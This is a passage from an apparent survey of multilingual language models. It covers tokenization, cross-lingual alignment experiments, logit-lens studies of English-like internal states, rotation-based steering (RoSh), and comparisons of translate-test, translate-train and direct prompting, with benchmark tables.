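Changing the vocabulary of an already trained model poses an extra difficulty, because the model has no learned vectors for the new entries. Replacing mBERT's whole vocabulary with one made for a single language helped in 20 of 24 cases, but this suits a developer who needs only that language. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) proposes adding entries to the existing vocabulary instead, so that the model keeps its old tokens for English and uses fewer tokens for the other language.

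### Changing the script or the encoding

Transliteration rewrites text in another script, usually one more common in the model's training data. The Hindi word for "cat" becomes "billi", which takes 5 bytes instead of 18. Transliteration may also help the model connect the word with related Latin-script text it was trained on. Shani and colleagues cite experiments in which transliteration improved results for languages with little or no pretraining text, but they don't say by how much. The method needs a reliable conversion program, and users who expect an answer in their own script need a second conversion.

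Some models read bytes or characters directly instead of using a tokenizer, so languages don't compete for entries in a shared vocabulary. Shani and colleagues report that such models narrow the gap between languages, again without giving figures, but need longer sequences and more computation. Byte premiums also remain. A model that reads bytes still needs 18 steps for the Hindi word and 3 for the English one, unless it can group bytes together.

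Replacing UTF-8 with an encoding such as MYTE addresses that problem more directly, by reducing the penalty for scripts that need several bytes per character. Developers would have to convert all training text and user input. A program can do this easily, but the model would be incompatible with existing vocabularies.

None of these encodings helps when people write the same word in several ways. Arabic and Hebrew writers can include or omit vowel marks, and many speakers of South Asian languages switch between their own script and the Latin alphabet. The training data then contains several rarer spellings instead of one common one, and the model has to learn that they mean the same thing.

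## Shared representations and the alignment of languages

The English word "dog" and its Greek translation enter a model as unrelated tokens, but transfer from English to Greek depends on the network turning them into similar vectors. Researchers call the degree to which this happens the alignment of languages. They have used experiments to explain fairly well where alignment comes from, but it is much less clear that improving it narrows the performance gap between English and other languages.

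### Alignment without translations

An encoder such as mBERT learns by filling in blanks, so words that fit the same blanks end up with similar vectors. This explains why "doctor" has a vector close to that of "nurse", but not why its vector should also be close to that of the Greek word for "doctor", which rarely fits a blank in an English sentence.

Pires and colleagues suspected that word pieces shared between languages help to align them. "Paris" and "1992" appear in both English and French text and start with the same vector in each. The vectors of words that often occur near them, such as "capital" and "capitale", could then become more similar. But when the researchers fine-tuned mBERT to find names in one language and tested it in another, it scored between 40% and 70% even on pairs of languages with almost no word pieces in common. An English-only BERT scored close to zero when the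 two languages used different scripts.

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, removed the anchors altogether. They pretrained small BERT models on two languages at a time, then repeated the training with "Fake-English", made by shifting the code of every English character by a large constant. Fake-English has the grammar and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with the other language. The table shows XNLI accuracy after fine-tuning on English or Fake-English examples.

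| Test language | Paired with English (%) | Paired with Fake-English (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 |

Anchors, such as word pieces shared between languages, can help a model but aren't necessary. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) found that removing shared word pieces lowered scores in French, Russian and Chinese by an average of 1.1 points. When they added anchors by randomly replacing some training words with dictionary translations, accuracy in Chinese rose from 68.3% to 72.1%.

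Philippy and colleagues list several studies of existing languages that found better transfer between languages with more shared vocabulary, and several that found no such link. Languages that share many words also tend to be related and to use the same script, so a correlation can't show which of these matters, but experiments with Fake-English can separate these factors.

A model does seem to need similar structure across languages. K and colleagues shuffled the words within sentences during pretraining, and with the heaviest shuffling, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% in Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi. Shuffling also makes each language harder to learn on its own, so not all of the loss comes from hiding similarities between languages. When they replaced the target-language text with random words drawn at their usual frequencies, accuracy was 34% to 36%, barely above chance.

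### Depth, shared layers and the amount of text

The network matters too. K and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the total number of parameters nearly constant.

| Layers | Fake-English (%) | Russian (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66.6 | 45.0 | 21.6 |
| 6 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 15.2 |
| 12 | 79.0 | 65.7 | 13.3 |
| 24 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 11.3 |

As depth increased from 6 to 24 layers, accuracy rose by 4.5 points in Russian but hardly changed in Fake-English, so depth mainly helped transfer. The gap ranged from 12.2 to 15.5 points as the number of attention heads changed, with no clear trend, so differences of a point or two mean little here.

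Wu and colleagues gave each language its own copy of some layers in an eight-layer model. Separating the bottom three layers lowered XNLI scores by 3.4 points, and separating the bottom six lowered them by 22.6. Separating the input vectors as well as those six layers increased the loss to 29.6 points, with Russian and Chinese close to chance. They froze the separate layers during fine-tuning, so separating six left only two layers to learn the task, which may have added to the loss. They suggest that the vectors of different languages form similar shapes, and that a network with limited capacity saves room by laying one shape over the other.

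In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether generative models trained separately on different languages still represent sentences in similar ways. Each model had learned a single language, with its own vocabulary and training texts. They compared the models using CKA, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Across 36 language pairs, CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78 when the two models read translations of the same sentences, and 0.17 when the researchers scrambled the sentence pairs. With matched translations, the score was 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

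A few dominant directions in the vectors can inflate CKA, so Zhou and colleagues added a stricter test. They found the rotation that best maps the English model's vectors onto the German model's. Then, while the German model completed a sentence about a capital city, they replaced one of its internal vectors with a rotated vector from the English model, which was processing a sentence about a different country. In most cases the German model's answer changed to the English model's city. The pattern held in five target languages. These models had no shared training that could have produced the similar shapes, so the similarity must come from the languages themselves and from what people write about in them.

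Similarity between the models rose steadily as their training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, although the models trained on more text were also larger. In *What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) found that the amount of text also matters for jointly trained models. They pretrained BERT on 15 languages and measured alignment by how high an English word's translation ranked among the nearest vectors in the other language. With 200,000 sentences per language, BERT did worse than word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, but with a million it did far better than both.

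Training BERT on pieces of only 20 tokens removed much of the advantage of having a million sentences per language. With 200,000 sentences per language, the shorter pieces improved alignment in several languages. A language with little text may therefore be poorly aligned as well as poorly learned. But every language in this experiment had the same amount of text, so it does not show what happens when a language with little text is trained alongside one with much more.

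Even in a well-aligned model, the vectors still carry the identity of the language. In a longer version of the study, *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (2020), the same researchers averaged mBERT's vectors over many sentences in each language and used the difference between two averages to shift a vector h from English towards French:

h′ = h + α · (mean_French − mean_English)

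When α was large enough and mBERT was given an English sentence, it predicted mostly French words at the sentence's positions, many of them translations of the English ones. The output was too poor to use as a translation, but it suggests that each of mBERT's vectors is roughly the sum of a meaning and an offset for the language.

### English-like states in generative models

Many generative models are trained mostly on English, which raises the question of whether they work internally in English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal workings of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

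They used the logit lens, which shows which token would score highest if a model stopped at an earlier layer. After its last layer, a model multiplies the current vector h by a matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, z = Uh, contains a score for every possible next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Because h has the same number of entries after every layer, a researcher can also apply U earlier, for example after layer 50 of 80.

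In one test, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave the French word "fleur" ("flower"). The prompt contained no English. In the largest model, the lens showed no clear candidate in the first 40 layers. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the top candidates were English words such as "flower", and the correct Chinese word took over only in the last ten layers. Much the same pattern appeared with German, French and Russian, and when the model had to fill in a missing word instead of translating.

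Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts, and that the English word for a concept happens to lie closer to that representation than its equivalents in other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back, because the lens reads only the part of a vector that bears on the next token. They measured how closely the vectors pointed towards output tokens in general. This was low (about 20% on their scale) until around layer 70, then rose to 30%, so the lens misses most of what the middle layers hold.

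Tokenization may also account for some of the English that appears in the lens. A model can't produce a word in one step if its vocabulary contains only pieces of that word. The Chinese test words were all single tokens, compared with 55% of the French ones and 13% of the Russian ones. On a task that only required repeating a word, Chinese rose in the lens no later than English, whereas English rose before the other languages.

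Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences instead of single words and reached a stronger conclusion. As Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the lens in English first, while grammatical words like "du" and "le" did not. They had four models write 720 sentences each and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared on the way to the output. In Mandarin, this happened for 41% of the words in Aya-23, a model trained on 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma 2, which they class as trained only on English.

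They also changed the vectors to see how the output responded. To make a model write about love, for example, one can subtract its vector for "hate" from its vector for "love" and add the difference while it writes:

h ← h + γ · (h_love − h_hate)

Such steering vectors worked best when Schut and colleagues computed them from English sentences, even when the prompt and output were in another language. They take this as evidence that the models choose their content words in an English-centered space. But a model trained mostly on English probably also has cleaner vectors for English words, and these could steer better even if the model doesn't choose its words in such a space.

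In another experiment, they mixed a model's vectors for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch in varying proportions. The language of the answer shifted from one to the other, with some preference for English, while accuracy changed little. This is consistent with a shared space that has a separate language component. Lasbordes and colleagues found a related pattern in training. When they taught copies of one model to reason in different languages, the weights changed similarly across copies in the middle layers but differently in the outer ones.

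None of these experiments tests whether English-like states cause the language gap. Schut and colleagues write that these states make models perform worse in other languages, but they did not compare the accuracy of models that pass through English more often with that of models that do so less often. English-like states could plausibly improve performance instead, since a model that passes through one while processing a Swahili question can draw on what it learned from English text. All the models in the logit-lens studies date from 2024 or earlier. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot apply it to closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

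### Training the languages into alignment

If good transfer depends on similar vectors, developers could train a model to produce them. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect parallel sentences, such as the English and German versions of speeches in the European Parliament.
2. Run a program that matches words within each pair. In "I ate the apple" and "Ich habe den Apfel gegessen", it should match "ate" with "gegessen".
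3. Continue training the encoder with a loss that pulls the vectors of matched words together.
4. Fine-tune the encoder on English examples of the task and test it in the other languages.

The loss in step 3 must also prevent the model from giving every word the same vector, which would match all translations perfectly but make the vectors useless. Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Multilingual Alignment of Contextual Word Representations*, minimized the squared distance between matched words and penalized moving the English vectors away from where they started, so the other languages' vectors had to move towards the English ones.

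Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, used a contrastive loss instead, which also pushes unrelated words apart. For a batch of B matched pairs, with s_i the vector of an English word and t_i the vector of its translation, the loss is:

L = −(1/2B) Σ_i [ log( e^(sim(s_i, t_i)/T) / Σ_j e^(sim(s_i, t_j)/T) ) + log( e^(sim(s_i, t_i)/T) / Σ_j e^(sim(s_j, t_i)/T) ) ]

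The function sim measures similarity, and T, which they set to 0.1, controls how heavily the loss penalizes wrong words that are almost as similar as the translation. The first fraction compares an English word with every foreign word in the batch, and the second compares a foreign word with every English one. Suppose an English word has a similarity of 0.8 to its translation and of 0.5 and 0.3 to two other foreign words. The first fraction is then e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵ + e³), or about 0.95, and adds only about 0.05 to the loss. If the 0.8 and 0.5 were swapped, the fraction would be about 0.05 and would add about 3.1. The translation only has to be closer than the alternatives, so a few wrong matches from step 2 should do less damage than they would with squared distances.

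Cao and colleagues applied their method to mBERT with 250,000 sentence pairs per language and tested it on XNLI.

| Language | Before alignment (%) | After alignment (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 80.4 | 80.1 | −0.3 |
| Spanish | 74.5 | 75.5 | +1.0 |
| French | 73.4 | 74.5 | +1.1 |
| German | 70.4 | 73.1 | +2.7 |
| Bulgarian | 68.7 | 73.4 | +4.7 |
| Greek | 67.0 | 71.4 | +4.4 |

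The average transfer gap fell from 9.6 points to 6.5. In Bulgarian and Greek, the aligned model did about as well as mBERT fine-tuned on machine-translated examples in those languages. With only 10,000 sentence pairs, the average gain outside English was 1.1 points. Rotating each language's vectors towards English, without changing the network, gained almost nothing.

Wu and Dredze could not reproduce this kind of improvement. They used a million sentence pairs for each of eight languages, tested four tasks instead of one, and repeated every fine-tuning run with five random seeds. The table gives averages over English and the eight other languages, and "parsing" again means dependency parsing.

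| Model | XNLI | Finding names | Parts of speech | Parsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mBERT | 70.1 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 52.6 |
| mBERT, squared distance | 69.7 | 67.1 | 78.0 | 52.2 |
| mBERT, contrastive | 70.5 | 68.0 | 78.8 | 53.1 |
| XLM-R Base | 76.4 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 57.3 |
| XLM-R Base, contrastive | 76.1 | 66.0 | 81.5 | 57.4 |
| XLM-R Large | 80.4 | 71.0 | 82.6 | 59.4 |

Repeating a run with another seed typically changed the XNLI average by 0.4 to 0.8 points, which was as large as any effect alignment had on mBERT's average. The contrastive loss helped mBERT slightly on parsing but did not help XLM-R Base. Switching to XLM-R Large without alignment training raised the XNLI score by 4 points. Wu and Dredze concluded that researchers should prioritize larger models and more raw text over parallel sentences.

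The two studies differ in ways that could explain part of the disagreement. Wu and Dredze did not test Bulgarian or Greek, where Cao and colleagues saw their largest gains, and an average that includes English dilutes any improvement in other languages. Cao and colleagues also chose their models by accuracy on labelled examples in all the test languages, while Wu and Dredze used only English examples. However, Cao and colleagues reported similar gains in Chinese and Arabic, which Wu and Dredze did test. A single run per model is weak evidence for a gain of 1 point in Spanish or French, because changing the seed alone can shift a language's score on this benchmark by several points. It is stronger evidence for the gains of more than 4 points in Bulgarian and Greek.

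### Is alignment a cause or a symptom?

Much of the case for alignment rests on a correlation. Cao and colleagues measured how often the nearest vector to a word's in mBERT belonged to its correct translation in the matching sentence. Languages that scored well on this measure also scored well on XNLI, and Cao and colleagues call alignment "causally predictive" of transfer. However, the comparison covers only five languages, and mBERT had its lowest scores on both measures in Greek and Bulgarian, which also differ from the other three in script.

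Almost everything that improves alignment, including more text and, up to a point, a deeper network, also improves how well a model learns the language. Zhou and colleagues found that pairs of models were more similar when they were better at predicting text (a rank correlation of −0.43 with the prediction error), and more similar still when the languages had similar grammar. Good alignment may be a result of learning a language well, in which case forcing the vectors of a badly learned language into alignment would achieve little. That would fit Wu and Dredze's results and the estimate by Artetxe and colleagues that misalignment accounts for only a small part of the transfer gap.

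To tell whether poor alignment causes the performance gap or is a symptom of poor representation, one would have to improve a language's alignment without changing how well the model represents it. Rotating all of a language's vectors together comes close, because it leaves the distances between them unchanged.

### RoSh: a weaker representation or a weaker read-out

Recent methods for large generative models usually leave the weights unchanged and alter the vectors while the model runs, often in its middle layers. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) describes several. INCLINE (2025) fits a matrix for each layer that maps vectors from another language to English ones. Latent-space intervention (2026) trains small networks that bring the languages into a common space. RoSh, the method *Fair Fact-Checking* proposes, only shifts and rotates the vectors.

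They asked eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, whether each of 1,500 statements in eight languages was true. They scored the models by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random true statement as more likely to be true than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the vectors in an earlier layer. If the probe succeeds where the model's answer fails, the earlier layer contained the information but the later layers did not use it.

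| | English | Other languages | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.026 |
| Model's own answer | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.046 |
| Lost between the two | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.021 |

The gap of 0.046 therefore has two parts of similar size. In languages other than English, the vectors contain less information about whether a statement is true, which accounts for 0.026, and the final read-out extracts less of what they contain, which accounts for 0.021 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). In Arabic, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.523, barely above chance, while the probe reached 0.871 on the same statements.

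A small example from the paper shows how a read-out can fail in this way. Suppose a model classifies statements as true or false by the first of two numbers. In English, this number is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. In Arabic, two true statements are at (4, 7) and (6, 7), and two false ones are at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The second number separates true from false, but the model uses the first, which is 4 or 6 in both cases. Subtracting the Arabic average (5, 5) and rotating the result 90 degrees clockwise moves the true statements to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the false ones to (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The model can then classify them correctly by the first number.

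RoSh does the same in thousands of dimensions. For a vector h in the target language, it computes:

h ← (h − mean_target) · R + mean_English

R is the rotation (strictly, any matrix that preserves distances) that brings the vectors of 750 statements closest to those of their English versions. It can be calculated exactly, without training. Ahmad and colleagues applied the correction at up to three layers, chosen separately for each language, and tested it on the other 750 statements.

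| Model | Gap before | Gap after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B | 0.116 | 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.006 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Llama 70B | 0.014 | −0.003 |

On average, RoSh closed 75% of the gap. Accuracy outside English rose from 72.7% to 75.7%, and the share of statements that a model judged correctly in English but wrongly in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%. The smallest models gained the most, with Llama 3B rising from 0.523 to 0.841 in Arabic. But DeepSeek 67B rose only from 0.642 to 0.658 in Arabic and stayed far behind.

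The rotation helped only when it was fitted to correctly paired statements. The models averaged 0.820 in this comparison without correction and 0.853 with RoSh. The average fell to 0.621 when Ahmad and colleagues fitted the rotation to scrambled pairs, and to 0.658 when they used a random rotation. This is better causal evidence for alignment than a correlation across languages, because the same model, with unchanged weights, answered better once its vectors lined up with the English ones.

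A mapping without the rotation constraint scored 0.786, worse than no correction. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that RoSh works because of the constraint. An unconstrained mapping might do better with more data, though, since 750 examples are far too few to fit one in 3,072 or more dimensions. On KLAR, a test of factual knowledge, RoSh raised accuracy by 5.63 points, compared with the 0.44 points that latent-space intervention's developers had reported.

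The 75% figure probably overstates how much of the gap is a read-out problem. In the researchers' breakdown, the extra read-out loss outside English accounts for less than half of the gap. RoSh closed more than that because, after the correction, the models extracted information more efficiently in the other languages than in English. The researchers used labelled statements in each non-English language to choose the layers that scored best, but did no comparable tuning for English. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tuning that would have helped English too.

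The test also favors a correction towards English, because the model had to answer with the English word "TRUE" or "FALSE" even though the instructions were in the language of the statement. A model given an Arabic prompt may have tended to answer in Arabic, which would lower its score for a reason unrelated to its ability to tell true statements from false ones. The statements also cover a narrow range. All 1,500 come from 18 templates, and nearly three quarters concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages, although Ahmad and colleagues describe them as a mix of news claims and encyclopedic facts. Some of the Polish statements are ungrammatical because the templates don't change noun endings.

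RoSh has not been tested on long answers or written reasoning, and its eight languages all have plenty of training text. In a language with less text, such as Yoruba, the part of the gap caused by weaker representations is probably larger, and rotating the vectors cannot add information they lack.

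## Translating into English, and translating the training data

Translation can compensate for a model's weak knowledge of a language. Translate-test translates the question into English, and translate-train translates English training examples into the target language. For fine-tuned classifiers, at least one of these methods usually beats zero-shot transfer. For chat models, the benefit of translating the question first depends heavily on the language, and it has often disappeared for languages with plenty of training text.

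### One XNLI item in both pipelines

The XNLI pair "You don't have to stay there." and "You can leave." has the label entailment. Suppose its Spanish version is "No tienes que quedarte ahí." and "Puedes irte." Translate-test handles it in three steps:

1. A developer fine-tunes an English model on the English training pairs.
2. A translator turns the Spanish pair into English, perhaps as "You don't have to stay there." and "You can go away."
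3. The English model chooses a label for the translated pair.

Step 2 can lose meaning. If the translator drops the "no", the premise becomes "You have to stay there." The English model would then answer "contradiction", which fits the translation but is wrong for the Spanish pair. Step 3 can fail even when the translation is accurate, because the model was trained on sentences that people wrote and is now given machine-translated English. "You can go away" is close enough in meaning, but few people would put it that way.

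In translate-train, the translator works before the test:

1. The translator turns the English training pairs into Spanish, and each pair keeps its label.
2. The developer fine-tunes a multilingual model, such as XLM-R, on the Spanish pairs.
3. The model reads the Spanish test pair as it stands.

If the translator dropped a "no" in step 1, one training pair out of about 393,000 would have the wrong label, which does little harm unless the translator makes the same mistake often. The test pair is not translated, so it is unaffected. However, the model trains on machine-translated Spanish and is tested on Spanish written by people. Unlike translate-test, translate-train also depends on how well the multilingual model handles Spanish.

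### Accuracy on six benchmarks

In 2023, Artetxe and colleagues compared these methods on six classification tests, translating with NLLB, an open model with 3.3 billion parameters. They used XLM-R for zero-shot transfer and translate-train, and two English encoders, RoBERTa and the stronger DeBERTa, for translate-test. All three networks are the same size apart from their vocabularies. The table shows accuracy averaged over each test's languages and five fine-tuning runs. Its translate-test results are from the researchers' improved version of that method.

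| Test | Zero-shot, XLM-R (%) | Translate-train, XLM-R (%) | Translate-test, RoBERTa (%) | Translate-test, DeBERTa (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XNLI (inference) | 80.1 | 84.3 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 87.1 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| MARC (Amazon reviews) | 60.6 | 60.8 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 69.1 | 67.6 | 75.7 | 81.3 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 84.6 | 86.7 | 91.2 | 93.8 |
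| EXAMS (school exams) | 36.0 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 46.0 |

Translate-test came first on four of the six tests, in some cases by a wide margin. Much of that margin comes from its English model, DeBERTa. With XLM-R in place of DeBERTa, the same pipeline scored 69.0% on XCOPA, no better than zero-shot transfer, so the whole 12-point gain on XCOPA comes from the better English model. This is still an advantage of translate-test, since a developer who translates everything into English can use the best English model available.

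On XNLI, the choice of English model matters much less. XLM-R scored 84.6% on English translations, only 2 points below DeBERTa. With an unmodified translator and ordinary training data, it scored 79.3%, slightly worse than zero-shot transfer. Two changes that made the training text and the translated test text more alike raised the score to 84.6%.

### Matching the training text to the translations

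In round-trip training, the developer runs each of the English model's training examples through a translator into another language and back into English, then adds the result to the original data. With 14 languages, this expands XNLI's 392,702 training pairs to about 5.9 million. Some of these contain wording typical of the translator, so the model has trained on that kind of English before the test.

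Document-level adaptation further trains the translator, NLLB, to recover the original English training data from its translations into the target languages. The parts of each example, such as premise and hypothesis, are joined so that NLLB learns to translate them together. The table shows how each change affected translate-test with RoBERTa.

| Version | XNLI | PAWS-X | MARC | XCOPA | XStoryCloze | EXAMS |
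| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 79.9 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 72.9 | 89.3 | 36.3 |
| Round-trip training | 85.2 | 89.9 | 58.8 | 74.3 | 91.2 | 36.2 |
| Document-level adaptation | 83.8 | 87.8 | 58.3 | 76.3 | 91.3 | 36.3 |
| Both | 85.9 | 89.3 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 91.2 | 36.4 |

Using both methods adds little to the better of the two, which would be expected if they fix the same mismatch. Translating the parts of an example together seems to matter most in the second method. Adapting NLLB one sentence at a time raised XNLI accuracy by only 0.9 points instead of 3.9. A translator given both sentences can use the same English word in each, and inference models rely on such shared words.

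Round-trip training also helped on the Amazon reviews, which customers wrote in their own languages, though by only 1.2 points. This small gain suggests that the method's benefit is not limited to translated test items, such as XNLI's non-English ones.

### How good the translator has to be

XNLI comes with official machine translations of its test items into English and of its training data into the other languages. Replacing these with NLLB translations raised accuracy by 3.1 points in translate-test (76.8% to 79.9%) but by only 0.2 points in translate-train (83.3% to 83.5%). (The paper's discussion attributes these gains to the wrong methods, but its tables are clear.) A bad translation in translate-test corrupts the item the model has to classify, while in translate-train it is one flawed example among many.

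Translate-train gained 1.0 point instead of 0.2 when NLLB picked words partly at random instead of searching for the most probable translation, probably because the training sentences became more varied.

Translator quality also helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about translate-test. Conneau and colleagues found it was the weakest method on XNLI, while another team got its best XCOPA results with it. XCOPA's official translations are 3.0 points better than NLLB's, and XNLI's are 3.1 points worse, so part of the difference between the two teams' results came from the translations. The improved pipeline with RoBERTa beat Conneau and colleagues' translate-test result on XNLI by 8.1 points.

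### Why reviews come out differently

In the improved pipeline, replacing XLM-R with DeBERTa, a better English model, raised accuracy by 12.3 points on XCOPA but by only 0.4 on the Amazon reviews. Predicting a star rating requires little knowledge of the world, and XLM-R does it about as well as an English-only model.

Translation therefore hurts performance on reviews and has hardly any benefit. XLM-R scored 60.6% on the original reviews and 58.8% on their English translations. Artetxe and colleagues attribute the drop to translation noise. A star rating often depends on how strongly a customer words a complaint, so a translator that tones down slang or exaggeration could easily make a two-star review read like a three-star one, although nobody checked the translated reviews for this. Translate-train avoids that loss, but it gained only 0.2 points over zero-shot transfer because XLM-R could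 already apply what it had learned in English to other languages.

### Soft translations

An ordinary translator has to commit itself to one word at a time. If it gives "leave" a probability of 0.6 and "go" a probability of 0.4, it writes "leave", and the classifier never learns that "go" was nearly as likely. Jauregi Unanue, Haffari and Piccardi (2023), in *T3L*, passed the probabilities on instead. For each position j in the translation, the classifier receives a weighted average of its own word vectors:

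ē_j = Σ_v p_j(v) · e(v)

Here p_j(v) is the probability of word v at that position and e(v) is the classifier's vector for v. In the example, the classifier gets 0.6 times its vector for "leave" plus 0.4 times its vector for "go". This "soft" translation also lets a developer train both networks together, because averaging the vectors, unlike choosing a single word, makes it possible to calculate how the translator should change to improve the final answer. The two networks must share a vocabulary.

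T3L averaged 67.4% on XNLI in 14 languages with no labelled examples in those languages, compared with 63.0% for the same kind of network classifying the original text directly. With 100 labelled examples per language for joint training, the scores were 68.6% and 63.5%, so most of the advantage existed before joint training. Without labelled examples, Thai gained 16 points, Swahili gained nothing, and Greek, which the translator did not cover, stayed at chance. These averages are all far below the 79.9% that Artetxe and colleagues got from an unmodified pipeline with a better translator and classifier.

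### Self-translation

Translate-test improves on direct use of a multilingual model partly because the translator has learned from large amounts of parallel text that the model never saw. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, tested whether translation still helps without that extra knowledge. They had generative models translate for themselves:

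1. The prompt gives four example sentences with their English translations, followed by the sentence to translate.
2. The model writes the English version. For XNLI, it translates the premise and the hypothesis separately.
3. The same model gets the English version in a new prompt and answers it.

The table compares this with prompting in the original language.

| Test | XGLM 7.5B, direct (%) | XGLM 7.5B, self-translated (%) | LLaMA 30B, direct (%) | LLaMA 30B, self-translated (%) |
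| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XNLI | 44.0 | 48.9 | 37.0 | 43.5 |
| PAWS-X | 51.6 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 55.6 |
| XCOPA | 60.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| XStoryCloze | 59.9 | 60.9 | 56.7 | 59.0 |
| MGSM | 0.8 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 16.3 |

The models evidently had more ability in these languages than their direct answers showed. Self-translation helped larger models more. It raised the average score by 0.3 points for the smallest XGLM and 2.3 points for the largest. In the largest models, it also helped more in languages with plenty of text. NLLB's translations gave even higher scores, but their advantage over self-translation shrank as the models grew.

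Some of the improvement may come from the prompts. For several tests, the direct prompts used templates that Google Translate had translated into each language, while the self-translated items used English templates. Lin and colleagues had scored 46.3% on XNLI with the same 7.5-billion-parameter XGLM by putting the untranslated sentences into English templates. That average is about midway between 44.0% and 48.9%, although it includes English, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

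### The case for direct prompting

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) gave early evidence that a strong enough model might not need translation. Google's PaLM solved mathematics problems in Bengali and Swahili about as well as it solved their English translations, as long as it wrote out its reasoning.

*Breaking the Language Barrier* (Intrator, Halfon and colleagues, 2024) then tested PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, in 108 languages. It compared direct prompting with translating the input through Google Translate and, where necessary, translating the answer back. The larger PaLM 2 model did better without translation on all six tests.

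| Test | Measure | Translated first | Direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belebele (reading) | Accuracy | 84.3 | 88.4 |
| XCOPA | Accuracy | 89.6 | 93.4 |
| XStoryCloze | Accuracy | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| XQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | Word overlap | 78.7 | 85.9 |
| TyDiQA-GP (finding an answer in a passage) | Word overlap | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| XL-Sum (summaries) | Word overlap | 25.4 | 28.0 |

Scoring by word overlap puts translation at a disadvantage, because an answer translated into English and back may use different words from the original passage. Intrator and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping questions whose reference answers were not preserved when translated into English and back. They also compared all the answers in English, and direct prompting still scored higher than translation on XQuAD, 86.7 to 83.1.

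Direct prompting was better in 94 of the 108 languages. Translation was consistently better in seven: Bambara, Cusco Quechua, Lingala, Oromo, Punjabi, Tigrinya and Tsonga. The researchers class all seven as low-resource, but direct prompting was also better in more than 85% of the low-resource languages they tested.

They argue that averages misled earlier researchers. In published GPT-4 results, direct prompting was better in most languages, but translation had the higher average because it produced very large gains in a few languages.

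The results of Etxaniz and colleagues and of Intrator and colleagues are compatible if translation itself costs some accuracy. Let E be a model's accuracy on the original English questions, L its accuracy in the other language and T the accuracy it loses by reading a translation. Translating first gives E − T, so it helps only when

E − L > T

The left side is the language gap. LLaMA's training data was mostly English and its gaps were large, so even a rough translation helped. PaLM 2's training data included far more multilingual text, and in most languages its gap was smaller than the loss from translation. The formula assumes that the model knows as much about the subject in English as in the other language, which may not be true of local facts.

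Tests on other models fit this account. *Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of giving GPT-3.5 a non-English question: translating it into English with Google Translate, or leaving it untranslated and having the model reason in English. Averaged over six tests, translation scored 1.8 points higher in languages with plenty of text and 9.4 points higher in the others. On XNLI, however, GPT-3.5 did better with untranslated sentences and English instructions. On real questions that users had asked ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 gave better answers without translation in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, while Llama 2, a more English-centered model, did better with translation in every language tested.

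### Newer models, by language

*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on Global-MMLU questions both in the original language and machine-translated into English.

| Language | Original (%) | Translated into English (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | 86.4 | 86.8 | +0.4 |
| German | 84.6 | 85.5 | +0.9 |
| Indonesian | 85.3 | 86.0 | +0.7 |
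| Hindi | 83.1 | 84.4 | +1.3 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 83.0 | +3.1 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 | +7.5 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 | 80.0 | +8.0 |
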